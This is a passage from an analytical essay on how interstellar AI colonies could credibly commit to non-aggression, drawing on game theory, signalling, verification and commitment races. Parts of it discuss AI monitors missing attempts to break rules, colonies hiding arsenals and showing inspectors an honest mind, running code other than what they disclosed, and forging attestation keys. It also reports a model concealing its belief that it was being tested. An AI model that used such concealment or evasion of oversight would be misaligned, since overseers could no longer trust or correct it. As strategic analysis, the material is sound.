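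The 63 per cent figure also holds only if colonies fail independently, which is unlikely if they run copies of the same AI. Shared code makes it less likely that any colony breaks the rule, but more likely that several do if one does. Suppose the designers are 90 per cent sure that their seed will never break the rule, and the other 10 per cent is the chance of a hidden flaw that makes each colony break it with a probability of one in 100 million per millennium. The average risk per colony is still one in a billion per millennium, but the chance that any colony breaks the rule in a million years falls to about 10 per cent. If the flaw exists, about ten colonies will break the rule in that time.

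The damage from a breach depends on what the colony does. Nobody could contain vacuum decay, but other colonies can unite against one that attacks with ordinary weapons. If they contained 99 out of every 100 such attackers, the chance of an uncontained attack within the million years would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

Lukas Finnveden doubted most of the threats on Stone's list. Stone gave a 75 per cent chance that self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilization. Finnveden replied that such machines might kill primitive civilizations, but that an advanced one could probably find and destroy the machines in time. Stone also expected a hostile superintelligence or alien civilization to win because attack would have the advantage. Finnveden thought this was less likely than not.

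Vacuum decay worried Finnveden more. But Stone's 50 per cent estimate came from a survey about whether decay is possible at all, and the respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything that is physically possible. Finnveden gave the counterexample of a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which physicists can describe but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

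Finnveden also expected people to find safeguards before settling the galaxy, such as AI monitors that travel with the settlers, much like Forethought's nightwatchmen. A monitored colony would break the rule only if it tried to and its monitor missed the attempt. If a colony tries with a probability of one in a thousand per millennium, and its monitor misses one attempt in a million, the risk is back to one in a billion per millennium, but nobody yet knows how to build a monitor that reliable.

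Stone worries that the first missions may leave before good monitors exist, though faster ships could deliver them later. A seed travelling at 1 per cent of light speed takes 1,000 years to cover ten light years. A monitor travelling at half the speed of light could leave 980 years later and arrive at the same time. But the settlers might refuse it, and a monitor bound by the draft clause could not force its way in.

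In later work on the "vulnerable universe", a term he takes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, Stone argues that catastrophe becomes inevitable only if those living in space are powerful, divergent and abundant. Removing any one of these conditions would be enough. A law upheld by a stronger enforcer could limit each colony's resources, every colony could run the same AI, or machines could harvest distant stars without any independent colonists. Stone's estimate of the probability that the danger is real varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 per cent.

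A non-aggression commitment reduces divergence on one point and lets colonies differ on everything else. It fits badly with Stone's enforcer, because the draft clause forbids force against a colony that is only preparing a dangerous experiment. A monitor inside the colony could stop the experiment without attacking from outside or waiting for news to cross light years. For disasters that nobody can contain, internal monitors therefore fit the rule better than a galactic police force.

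### When one colony outgrows another

Colonies that have kept the rule may still fear each other if one grows faster. The earlier example of an old colony and a young one showed why a declining side might attack now instead of trusting a promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated how large the shift in power must be. Let *d* be the share of the resources that war would destroy, and *s* the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If both sides are very patient, the declining side prefers war now when

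*s*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what the colony gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the fighting destroys. If war destroys 5 per cent of the resources, a shift in the odds of just over 5 percentage points is enough to make fighting now worthwhile. If war destroys 20 per cent, the shift must exceed 25 points, and if war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. In the earlier example, war destroyed 20 per cent and the odds moved by 50 points, so the shift was large enough.

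Slow growth does not always help. If the shared region in that example yields a steady income, and the odds change only at the end of the thousand years, the young colony could offer the old one all the income until then. By Powell's reasoning, the old colony would still attack if it discounted the future by less than about 0.04 per cent a year, valuing next year's income almost as highly as this year's. An AI that plans for millions of years might be that patient.

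Powell shows that surprise attacks work the same way, because a side that waits lets its rival strike first. If striking first adds *f* to a side's chance of winning and being struck first subtracts *f*, waiting lowers that chance by 2*f* compared with striking first. With 20 per cent of the resources at risk, an *f* of more than 12.5 points leads to war.

Concessions can also shift power. In Powell's example, control of the Golan Heights made its holder stronger in the next dispute, and control of a star would do the same. Colonies can trade small concessions peacefully, but a concession that shifts the odds of winning far enough can cause a war. Giving up one star matters much less to a colony with a thousand than to one with two, so bargaining should become safer as colonies grow.

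Powell also describes wars that start because deterrence uses too many resources. For example, two equal colonies might evenly split resources worth 100, with each putting 10 into weapons for as long as the other exists. Peace leaves each with 40. If war would destroy 10 per cent of the resources and let the winner take the rest and disarm, an even chance of winning is worth 45. A believable non-aggression commitment would remove this motive by letting both colonies put less into weapons.

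Goldstein, writing about war between AIs and humans, argues that AI power may rise in sudden jumps, as systems gain unexpected abilities or improve themselves. Leaders who see a rival rising quickly tend to expect it to end up far ahead, and they have less time to find allies or negotiate. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities. Colonies could agree to a cap, but they would learn of a neighbour's violation only years later.

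Wars can also start because the two sides disagree about who would win. If war destroys 20 per cent of resources worth 100 and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 from fighting, which is 70 per cent of the remaining 80. No division can give both sides that much. Colonies with similar machines should estimate each other's strength better than strangers would, at least until their designs diverge.

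A shared rule removes the motive for preventive war only if the declining colony believes the rule will hold. In the earlier example, the old colony gets 70 if the young one honours their agreement, 20 if they fight later, and 60 if they fight now. Waiting is therefore better only if the old colony is more than 80 per cent sure that the young one will keep the rule. The rule also forbids the old colony to strike first, but fear would give it a motive to reinterpret the rule.

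### Deals before launch

Such matters are easiest to settle before anyone knows who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers that each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining overwhelming superiority. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. The powers could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

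Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable. If each tenfold increase counts as one point, 10,000 units are worth 4 points and 1 unit is worth 0. The gamble averages 2 points, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The deal gives each side 5,000 units, which is fifty times that amount.

Both powers would accept an even split only while each one's chance of winning the race is between about 8 and 92 per cent. The benefit of splitting also depends on how they value resources. A power that valued every unit equally would gain nothing, because the gamble would be worth about 5,000 units to it, the same as the split. An AI that wanted as many stars as possible would value resources this way, so the powers should negotiate before giving such an AI control.

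Forethought suggests that the two sides enforce the deal by growing in step and punishing small violations. This works only if each side can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both sides care enough about the future. Light delay affects each of these conditions differently.

Colonies are hardest to monitor while they are young. If a colony's industry doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold before a neighbour ten light years away sees the growth begin. A mature colony already uses most of its star's output, so it is less able to grow unexpectedly, though it could still develop weapons in secret. The second condition may become easier to meet with distance, because mature, dispersed colonies are hard to destroy in one attack.

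The farther apart colonies are, the more patient they must be for the threat of punishment to deter cheating. Using the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that honouring the deal yields 3 a year, cheating yields 4 a year until punishment arrives, and both sides then get 1 a year for good. If the colonies are ten light years apart, news of the violation takes ten years to arrive, and a punishment sent at light speed takes another ten. Cheating then leaves a colony worse off if it discounts the future by less than about 5.5 per cent a year. At 1,000 light years, the limit falls to about 0.055 per cent.

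But too much patience makes preventive war attractive. With these invented payoffs and the shift in power from the earlier example, colonies ten light years apart avoid both problems if their discount rates are between 0.04 and 5.5 per cent. At 1,000 light years, the range shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.055 per cent. Punishing violations could therefore help keep peace between neighbours, but distant colonies need a commitment that works without punishment.

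Forethought also considers a jointly built enforcer, controlled by AI that both powers have designed. Such a body has never been workable between states, because whoever captured it would dominate everyone else. For seeds, the enforcer could be a nightwatchman that both powers design and inspect together before launch.

Early deals can also be unwise because people may not yet understand what they are giving up. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. But an expiry date may lead each side to race to be stronger when talks resume. Founding powers could make the ban on attacking permanent, divide only the nearest stars, and let whoever arrives first claim the rest.

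### What siblings have that aliens lack

Colonies from Earth begin with the same code, historical records and language, none of which they would share with aliens at a first meeting. Each colony therefore knows what rule the other started with, and can check its neighbour's account of an old dispute against its own archive. If they disagree about whether an act was an attack, they can refer to the definition they both inherited.

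*War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2016) found that more closely related populations are more likely to fight each other. It suggests that related groups want the same things, and that rulers prefer to conquer people similar to their own because one government can satisfy them more easily. Sister colonies would likewise want the same kinds of stars, and might be able to run each other's factories without changing them.

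These motives depend on which goals the colonies share. Colonies become rivals if each wants its own descendants to hold as many stars as possible. But if every colony wants the stars to be full of happy lives and does not care who settles them, a neighbour's success is as good as its own. Designers can reduce conflict between sibling colonies by choosing the second kind of goal before launch, but they cannot choose the goals of aliens.

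Shared history also loses its value if colonies stop communicating. Neighbours 7.5 light years apart can get an answer to a question in 15 years, and could use such exchanges to keep their languages and definitions aligned. Colonies that spread in opposite directions through the galaxy and meet again after a million years may have nothing in common except an old text.

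## Why a rival would believe the commitment

Sister colonies can look up the rule each of them started with. An alien expander knows only what it can observe and what the colony tells it, and a berserker could make the same claims. In Dam's model, too, only a civilization itself knows whether it is hostile.

A rival can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a pledge should change its estimate that the sender is peaceful. Suppose the rival thinks that 90 per cent of senders are peaceful, and that every peaceful sender would broadcast a pledge. If every hostile sender would broadcast it too, the estimate stays at 90 per cent. If only a tenth of hostile senders would, then out of 1,000 senders, 900 peaceful ones and 10 of the 100 hostile ones broadcast it, so the chance that a pledge comes from a peaceful sender is 900/910, or about 99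 per cent.

A more suspicious rival needs more evidence. If it initially puts the chance that the sender is peaceful at 10 per cent, the same message raises that estimate only to 53 per cent, and a second, independent signal of the same quality raises it to 92 per cent. Silence is weak evidence of hostility, because small peaceful colonies have good reason to hide. If half of peaceful senders and a tenth of hostile ones broadcast the pledge, a rival that hears nothing should lower an estimate of 90 per cent only to 83 per cent.

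### When talk alone can work

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied how cheap talk affects two countries deciding whether to arm. Nearly all countries in the model prefer that neither side arms, but a few will arm whatever happens. Every country wants the other to stay unarmed, so we would expect them all to send the same peaceful message, which would then carry no information.

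Baliga and Sjöström found an exception, which they illustrate with three types of country. A very tough country always arms, a normal one arms only if it is almost sure the other will, and a fairly tough one wants to do whatever the other does. The fairly tough country does best by sending a hostile message, which makes the other side more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty about what that side will do. The other two types send the peaceful message. In the full model, if countries that always arm are rare enough, talking can reduce the probability of an arms race from 100% to almost zero.

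Baliga and Sjöström warn that this does not carry over to starting wars if striking first brings a large advantage. They also give the example of Germany using cheap talk to deceive Britain in 1935, when it agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Hitler did not intend to respect the agreement and used the time to arm.

Talk can fail even between two peaceful parties. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, modelled countries that each have their own slightly inaccurate estimate of whether attack or defence has the advantage. One country may be certain that peace is better for both and that the second agrees, yet be unsure whether the second knows that the first is certain. In the model, this doubt is enough to make both choose conflict, however small the errors in their estimates. The result holds only if conflict is not too risky a choice. In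 their simplest examples, conflict must be the risk-dominant outcome, as war was in the earlier calculation when strikes succeeded more than half the time.

Acharya and Ramsay also found that, in their model, letting one side speak never helps and letting both speak often doesn't either. Nobody knows whether attack or defence has the advantage between stars, so two honest expanders could face this problem.

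### What a signal has to cost

A signal separates peaceful senders from hostile ones if a hostile sender would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being trusted, while a peaceful sender would lose less than it would gain. Suppose that being trusted would let a hostile sender seize 100 systems and would spare a peaceful one from building weapons worth 30 systems. If sending the signal means giving up 20 systems, both will send it. If it means giving up 50, only the hostile sender will, and the signal becomes evidence of bad intentions. To separate the two, the signal must require giving up something worth much more to an aggressor, in this case more than 100 systems to the hostile sender and less than 30 to the peaceful one.

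*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make its word believable. It can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilize troops, or it can tie its hands, so that its own public will punish it for going back on its word. In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs with either kind of signal, and leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) finds that bluffing becomes possible when one action does both, as when mobilization sinks costs and also ties a government's hands by improving its chance of victory.

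*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added instalment costs, which the sender will keep incurring, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did when costs were low. A colony could create a reducible cost by leaving a fuel store within a rival's reach and taking back a share after each peaceful century, provided the rival did not keep the fuel.

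A built-in rule constrains a seed, but a rival cannot examine the machine that contains it. The colony therefore needs to pair the rule with some act the rival can see. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled how such acts can build trust, and Yoder and Haynes tested his model on people in a laboratory (*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, 2020).

In Kydd's game, two players each choose twice whether to cooperate. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 for exploiting the other, −1 for being exploited, and 0 if neither cooperates. A hostile player gets 2 for exploiting the other and 1 if both cooperate. In a single round, a benign player who thinks the other is benign with probability *t* expects 3*t* − 1 from cooperating and *t* from refusing, so it cooperates if *t* is above one half.

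The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by α, which sets the stakes. When trust is below one half, these payoffs imply that first-round cooperation identifies benign players if

2*t* < α < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If the stakes are lower, hostile players have a reason to cooperate at first and betray the other player in the second round, and if they are higher, benign players are too afraid to cooperate.

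| Initial trust | First-round stakes that work, relative to the second round |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 to 4 |
| 25% | 0.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.02 to 0.0204 |

Kydd concluded that benign players can always find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other. But the table shows that at 1 per cent trust, they have to set the stakes to within about 2 per cent, which strangers could hardly do without knowing each other's payoffs. In the laboratory, benign players recognized each other best at intermediate stakes, but even the best signals left considerable doubt. Low initial trust also made cooperation much less common, contrary to Kydd's claim.

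### Signals that cross light years

Yoder and Haynes list signals that states can send, including cutting their forces, passing up easy chances to expand and investing in defensive technology. Expanders could try similar signals.

| Signal | Visible across light years? | Hard to fake? | Current despite the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a buffer zone of empty stars | Mostly, though quiet machines could hide there | Only if it lasts for millennia | Partly, since crossing it takes time |
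| Slowing expansion | Yes, if the expander's industry is visible | Only if it loses stars for good | No, the expander may have sped up again |
| Building structures useful only for defence | Only large ones | Few such structures exist | Depends how quickly they could become weapons |
| Exposing assets as hostages | Yes | Not if the sender has backups | No, the sender may have moved them |
| Sparing weaker civilizations | If the rival can see them | Harder with each one spared | As a record, but not as a guarantee |

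A buffer zone has some value even to a rival that doesn't believe the commitment, because it gives warning of an attack. With a zone 100 light years wide, the rival sees a craft leave the far side a century before it arrives if it travels at half the speed of light, but only about a year before at 99 per cent. A buffer takes much longer to prove peaceful intentions. Suppose a hostile expander gives up the output of 10 systems while it pretends to be peaceful, then seizes 100 systems for good. If it discounts the future by 0.1 per cent a year, pretending is worthwhile unless the rival stays on guard for about 2,400 years. At 0.01 per cent, the rival would have to stay on guard for about 24,000 years.

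A frontier colony that slows down will lose the empty stars ahead of it to faster colonies. If an expander's whole frontier slowed on a date fixed in advance, a rival would learn that the expander's colonies keep an inherited rule even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Unlike a promise, this is some evidence that a built-in rule could last. But a berserker's copies might follow orders just as faithfully, so the rival would still not know whether the expander's colonies had a rule against attacking.

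Defensive structures are less reassuring because few are only defensive. Even scattering a population among billions of habitats, which looks harmless, protects it against retaliation and so makes it safer for that population to strike first.

Hostages give the sender a reason not to attack, because it would lose them if it did. By Korhonen's standard for deterrence, a sender with a thousand star systems would have to leave between 10 and 100 of them exposed to the rival's weapons. The rival would also need to know that these systems were valuable, but a civilization of software could fill them with copies of its citizens and keep the originals at home. It could also evacuate them before attacking, and a rival ten light years away would not see this for ten years.

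Sparing a weak neighbour is stronger evidence, especially if the expander could have destroyed it unseen. In Ou's second simulation, even non-hostile civilizations struck most of the much smaller ones they found. Suppose nine in ten of the civilizations that would attack the rival would already have destroyed this neighbour. Its survival is then as informative as the message that only a tenth of hostile senders would copy. An expander could spare one neighbour just to appear peaceful, but sparing many would mean giving up more of what an aggressor wants.

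### Inspecting the machine

A colony could also send the rival its source code. Sending an AI with a trillion 16-bit weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would take less than five hours at a billion bits a second. But the colony might send one program and run another. Korhonen thinks little short of a physical visit could verify anything a distant civilization claims.

Visits have limits too. Suppose an expander has 1,000 systems and has hidden forbidden weapons in ten. Inspectors who visit 100 systems chosen at random will miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time. If they visit 300, that falls to about 3 per cent. If the systems are spread over hundreds of light years, some of the reports will be centuries old when they reach home.

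Remote attestation, which engineers already use on Earth, is a partial substitute for a visit. A manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software the machine has loaded, signs it with the key and sends it to whoever asked. The signed reply includes a random number the questioner chose, so nobody can reuse an old reply. Anyone with the manufacturer's matching public key can check the signature.

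This shows that something holding the secret key reported that fingerprint after the question arrived. The check works only if the manufacturer was honest, nobody has extracted the key, and the chip is in the computer that controls the weapons. An alien rival has no reason to assume any of this, because the colony or its makers built the chip.

Colonies from Earth could do better, since designers could put such chips in every seed and give every colony the public keys. But new colonies would need new chips, and an existing chip would have to sign each new key. A colony would have centuries to try to extract a private key from one of its chips, and if it succeeded, it could sign any number of false keys.

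A colony might also worry that sending its code would show an enemy how to attack. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The colony could publish a sealed version of its program, which it could not change later, and use such a proof to show how the sealed program responds in particular test cases.

In the simplest proofs of this kind, the rival sends random challenges. A cheat has an even chance of passing each one, and so about one chance in a million of passing twenty. Between stars ten light years apart, twenty rounds one after another would take 400 years. The colony could instead send a complete proof in one message, but such proofs usually assume that the sender cannot solve certain mathematical problems. That assumption is dangerous when the sender's civilization may be a billion years older than the rival's. The proof also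 covers only the sealed program, so the colony would again need hardware that the rival trusts to show that this program controls the weapons.

A rival might learn little even from a genuine copy of the code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that training an AI system produces hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, not lines of code that someone can debug. Even the makers of such systems have trouble reading them. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has shifted towards research that could help with safety now or within 18 months, partly out of concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned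 away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Researchers have made progress on translating parts of a model's thinking. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. An alien inspector would also have to build its translator from copies of the mind it distrusted, and the descriptions would be in that mind's language. Running those copies could be dangerous, because the program itself may be a weapon.

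The post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AIs could redesign their own minds to be easier to read if being trusted brought enough benefits. But an AI could secretly change its surroundings first. A colony might build a hidden arsenal with its own controls, delete all record of it, and then present an honest mind for inspection.

The post also considers giving the commitment to a simple automatic device, separate from the mind. Soviet engineers presumably built nuclear controls that sensors alone could trigger. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly imagines AIs deploying subagents "bound to auditable instructions". A single device can carry out a promise to retaliate, but a promise never to attack has to cover every weapon the colony owns or could build, including those the device does not control. If verification did work, a program could make its restraint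 depend on what it found in the other's code.

### Building a successor together

Two AIs that cannot understand each other's code could build a third AI together. They would negotiate its design and construct it at a shared site, with each side checking every step. They would then hand over all their weapons and resources to it and shut themselves down. Neither would have to understand the other's code, because that code would no longer control anything.

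*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a less drastic version, in which several AIs build an arbitrator far more capable than any of them, only to judge whether each party's promises are sincere. If the AIs had similar abilities, none could easily bias it in secret. But the resources it used might outweigh the benefits of trust. Even a much more capable system might also be unable to read a complex mind, so the arbitrator might have to judge honesty partly from a party's origins and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

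Both versions require physical contact. Suppose two civilizations are ten light years apart and send envoys at half the speed of light to a site midway between them. The envoys arrive after ten years and can then negotiate without signal delay, although news of any agreement takes another five years to reach home. They can watch each other build the new AI, but neither can check from there that the other's civilization has handed over every weapon. Each territory would also need its own copy of the new AI, which only the civilization there could watch.

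The handover therefore brings back the original problem in a smaller form. Each side knows the new AI's goals and has to worry only about weapons the other side kept back and copies altered later. Sister colonies could avoid much of this if their makers built a nightwatchman together before launch.

### Enough confidence to hold fire

A rival may not need proof that the other side will hold its fire. The table uses Ou's threshold for striking to show roughly how confident of this a rival that cares only about survival must be. It also shows how reliable a signal must be to convince a rival that starts at even odds, assuming peaceful civilizations always send the signal and never strike first.

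| Chance that a strike succeeds | Confidence needed to refrain | Largest share of hostile senders who could copy the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | All of them, so no signal is needed |
| 70% | 70% | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% |

A weak signal of the commitment is enough if strikes often fail. Better defences reduce the evidence a rival needs, and may do more for peace than a better proof of the commitment.

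Long observation could supply that evidence, but only if the neighbour has had chances to attack profitably. Suppose a hostile civilization takes half of the chances it gets. A rival that initially thinks its neighbour is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile should be 67 per cent confident that it is peaceful after seeing it pass up one chance, and 99 per cent confident after seven. These figures assume that a hostile neighbour would not wait for a better opportunity, but a patient aggressor would spare seven small civilizations if that helped it surprise a large one.

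Mistakes can also destroy trust that took centuries to build. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) analyse repeated encounters in which each side gradually learns what the other is like but sometimes misreads its actions. Such encounters can produce spirals and cycles of conflict. Suppose a peaceful neighbour does something that looks like an attack in 1 per cent of centuries, and a hostile one in 10 per cent. Each quiet century then multiplies the odds that the neighbour is peaceful by 1.1, and each apparent attack divides them by ten, so one false alarm cancels the evidence from about 24 quiet centuries.

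*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models reassurance between generations that remember past encounters imperfectly. After an alarming encounter, a normal member of the older generation sometimes sends the younger one a reassurance that requires a sacrifice, and bad members sometimes copy it. These reassurances make conflict less likely to start. But if failed attempts at reconciliation can become public, the conflicts that do start last longer. A colony might therefore do better to explain an accident to its neighbour over a narrow beam than to broadcast it, even though it wants everyone to know about its pledge.

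### Signals between alien minds

A rival must also be able to recognize a signal. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move, often produces cooperation on Earth. Lane points out that the strategy fails when neither side knows what the other's actions mean, because one misunderstanding can start endless retaliation.

A sacrifice is easier for a rival to understand than a promise, but the rival still has to know what the sender values. Lane argues that nearly every intelligent agent will want resources, and also that an advanced civilization could get all the materials it needs around its own star. Such a civilization may think that a colony that leaves a hundred stars empty has given up nothing of value. Goldstein adds that different kinds of mind may analyse the same information differently. He proposes designing AIs to reason more like humans, which people could do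 for machines built on Earth but not for aliens.

Two expanders could start with gestures so small that a misunderstanding would do little harm. Each might withdraw from one disputed star, wait to see whether the other did the same, and if so double the number each round. This follows Kydd's advice to begin with low stakes, and repetition would help each side see that the withdrawals were deliberate. If both act at the same time, each round takes as long as light needs to cross between them. Going from one star to 128 takes seven further rounds, or 70 years at a distance of ten light years. At 1,000 light years it takes 7,000 years, long enough for one side to outgrow the other, which would give the slower-growing side a new reason to strike.

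## Races to commit first

A government that launches a seed with fixed rules binds itself before it knows whom the seed will meet. This can help, because no rival can bully a colony into dropping a rule that the colony cannot change. But the rival may have launched seeds with fixed rules too, and if the two sets of rules conflict, neither side can back down.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both die. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver must then swerve or crash.

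Two expanders dividing a region of 100 star systems can face the same choice. In this invented example, each side either asks for half or demands 60. A side that asked for half will settle for 40 if the other demands 60. If both demand 60, they fight, and the war leaves each with 20.

| | B asks for half | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks for half** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

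If A commits to demanding 60 and B learns of this before choosing, B does better by accepting 40 than by fighting. If neither can see what the other has done, demanding 60 is better than asking for half when the chance that the other side asks for half is above two thirds. Suppose both sides put that chance at 70 per cent. Each then expects an average of 48 systems from demanding 60 and 47 from asking for half, so both demand 60 for an expected gain of one system. Each ends up with 30 fewer systems than if both had asked for half.

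Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, modelled negotiators who can bind themselves at little cost. If every attempt to do so succeeds, the model has only three possible outcomes. In two of them one side takes all the gains, and in the third conflict is highly likely.

People in a laboratory did much better. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of participants divided 12 euros. When both could commit at the same time, most committed to about half, and in the later rounds they lost almost nothing to failed deals. But these participants shared the idea that half is fair and had several rounds to learn how others behave, and two alien civilizations may have neither advantage.

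### Committing too early

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this danger is worst for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents are "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and "cowards" because they give in to any threat they believe. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have done, and wants the others to learn of its commitment before they make their own. "First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order.

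An agent in this race may commit while it still knows very little. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard definitions of a fair deal, and they can give different answers. Suppose A could use all 100 systems in a region but B could use only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could use, which is 67 for A and 33 for B. If A follows the second definition and B the first, they demand 117 systems between them, and each is committed to punishing the other's demand as bullying.

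An obvious objection is that an intelligent agent would see this coming and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that all agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing sooner. He is not certain that the problem is big.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler case. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they discover that the other has done the same and that the demands are incompatible. Each could instead make a demand that it would drop if it found that the other had also demanded 60 per cent. But a rival that expected it to back down would have a reason to demand more, so each may prefer a demand it cannot withdraw.

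Light delay means it takes much longer for one party to learn of another's commitment. Suppose two parties each lock in a demand at a random moment in the same 10,000 years. If news takes *d* years to travel between them, the chance that neither hears of the other's demand before locking in its own is 1 − (1 − *d*/10,000)².

| Time before each can see the other's commitment | Chance that both commit blind |
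|---|---|
| 1 day (two AIs on Earth) | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 10 years | 0.2% |
| 100 years | 2% |
| 1,000 years | 19% |
| 10,000 years | 100% |

Civilizations expanding from far apart will almost certainly commit before seeing each other. In the earlier example of two civilizations a billion light years apart, the later one launches 400 million years before it sees its rival.

But distance also removes much of the need to hurry. If one of those civilizations delayed its launch by a thousand years to think about its rules, the border would move about 250 light years towards it, out of hundreds of millions. Unseen aliens therefore give designers little reason to commit before they have thought. Rivals on Earth are a stronger reason to rush, because a competitor that launched a thousand years earlier at half the speed of light could already have seeds 500 light years away.

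### Whether a peace pledge joins the race

If both sides promise never to attack first, they can both keep their promises without fighting, even if they made them without knowing about each other. Two demands for 60 systems, by contrast, would conflict. In this respect, a non-aggression commitment is the safest kind to make without knowing what the other side has committed to.

A non-aggression pledge can weaken the position of whoever makes it. A driver who publicly vows to swerve will lose the game of chicken, and a colony that gives up the threat of attack may similarly get a smaller share of the region. How much it loses depends on how the designers word the pledge.

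| Pledge | Risk of exploitation | Risk of accidental war |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional peace, with no force even in defence | Very high, since a rival can take anything without a fight | None from the colony's side |
| Peace unless attacked | Moderate, since a rival can still take whatever the rule does not count as an attack | Moderate, since the colony may mistake an accident for an attack or define "attack" differently |
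| Peace only toward those who carry the same rule | Low, if the colony can verify the other side's rule | High, since nearly every stranger falls outside the rule |

Suppose a colony meets 90 peaceful civilizations and 10 hostile ones, and in one meeting out of 20, an accident looks like an attack. Under unconditional peace, no accident leads the colony into war, but any of the ten hostile civilizations could destroy it. Under peace unless attacked, the colony can defend itself against those ten, but it might retaliate by mistake against four or five of the peaceful ones. The third pledge protects only civilizations whose rule the colony recognizes as its own. If one peaceful civilization in ten has such a rule, the pledge protects nine of them and leaves the other 81 as permitted targets.

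The draft clause takes the middle form. A pledge limited to those who carry the same rule would suit sister colonies, which share a text. It would hardly be a peace pledge toward aliens, since they would qualify only if they had written the same rule independently.

None of these pledges specifies how much territory a colony may ask for. According to *Space races*, when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see what each other is doing, the group with more resources completely pre-empts the other. The other group can therefore end up with nothing even if neither attacks.

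The race to commit can move from weapons to territory. A rule of first arrival lets a colony keep every empty star it reaches, so committing to the rule is also a demand for territory. Two expanders that follow this rule can coexist, but one that follows it will clash with one that insists on equal shares, and the right to retaliate could turn that clash into a war.

Designers could lower the risk by making the ban on attacking permanent and the territorial claims modest. If each side is content with 45 of 100 systems, ten are left to divide later, and each can accept a rival that demands up to 55. A rival that knew this could demand all ten, so the colony would be giving up some territory for a lower chance of war.

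### Programs that read each other

A pledge that depends on the other side's rule can work very well if each side can read the other's code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which players submit computer programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this program:

```
IF the other program is identical to this one
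    THEN hold
    ELSE strike
```

With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of the program both hold and get 3 each. If B submits any other program, A's program strikes, and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so peace is stable in a game where both sides would ordinarily strike. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any feasible result that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself when the others try to minimize its payoff.

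The program is brittle, because a single extra space in one copy would start a war. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a sturdier one that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. With a small probability, say 10 per cent, it holds. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but after about ten on average, one of them holds without running another simulation, and the rest copy it. A program that always strikes would find this one holding a tenth of the time and average 1.3, far less than the 3 it would get by holding.

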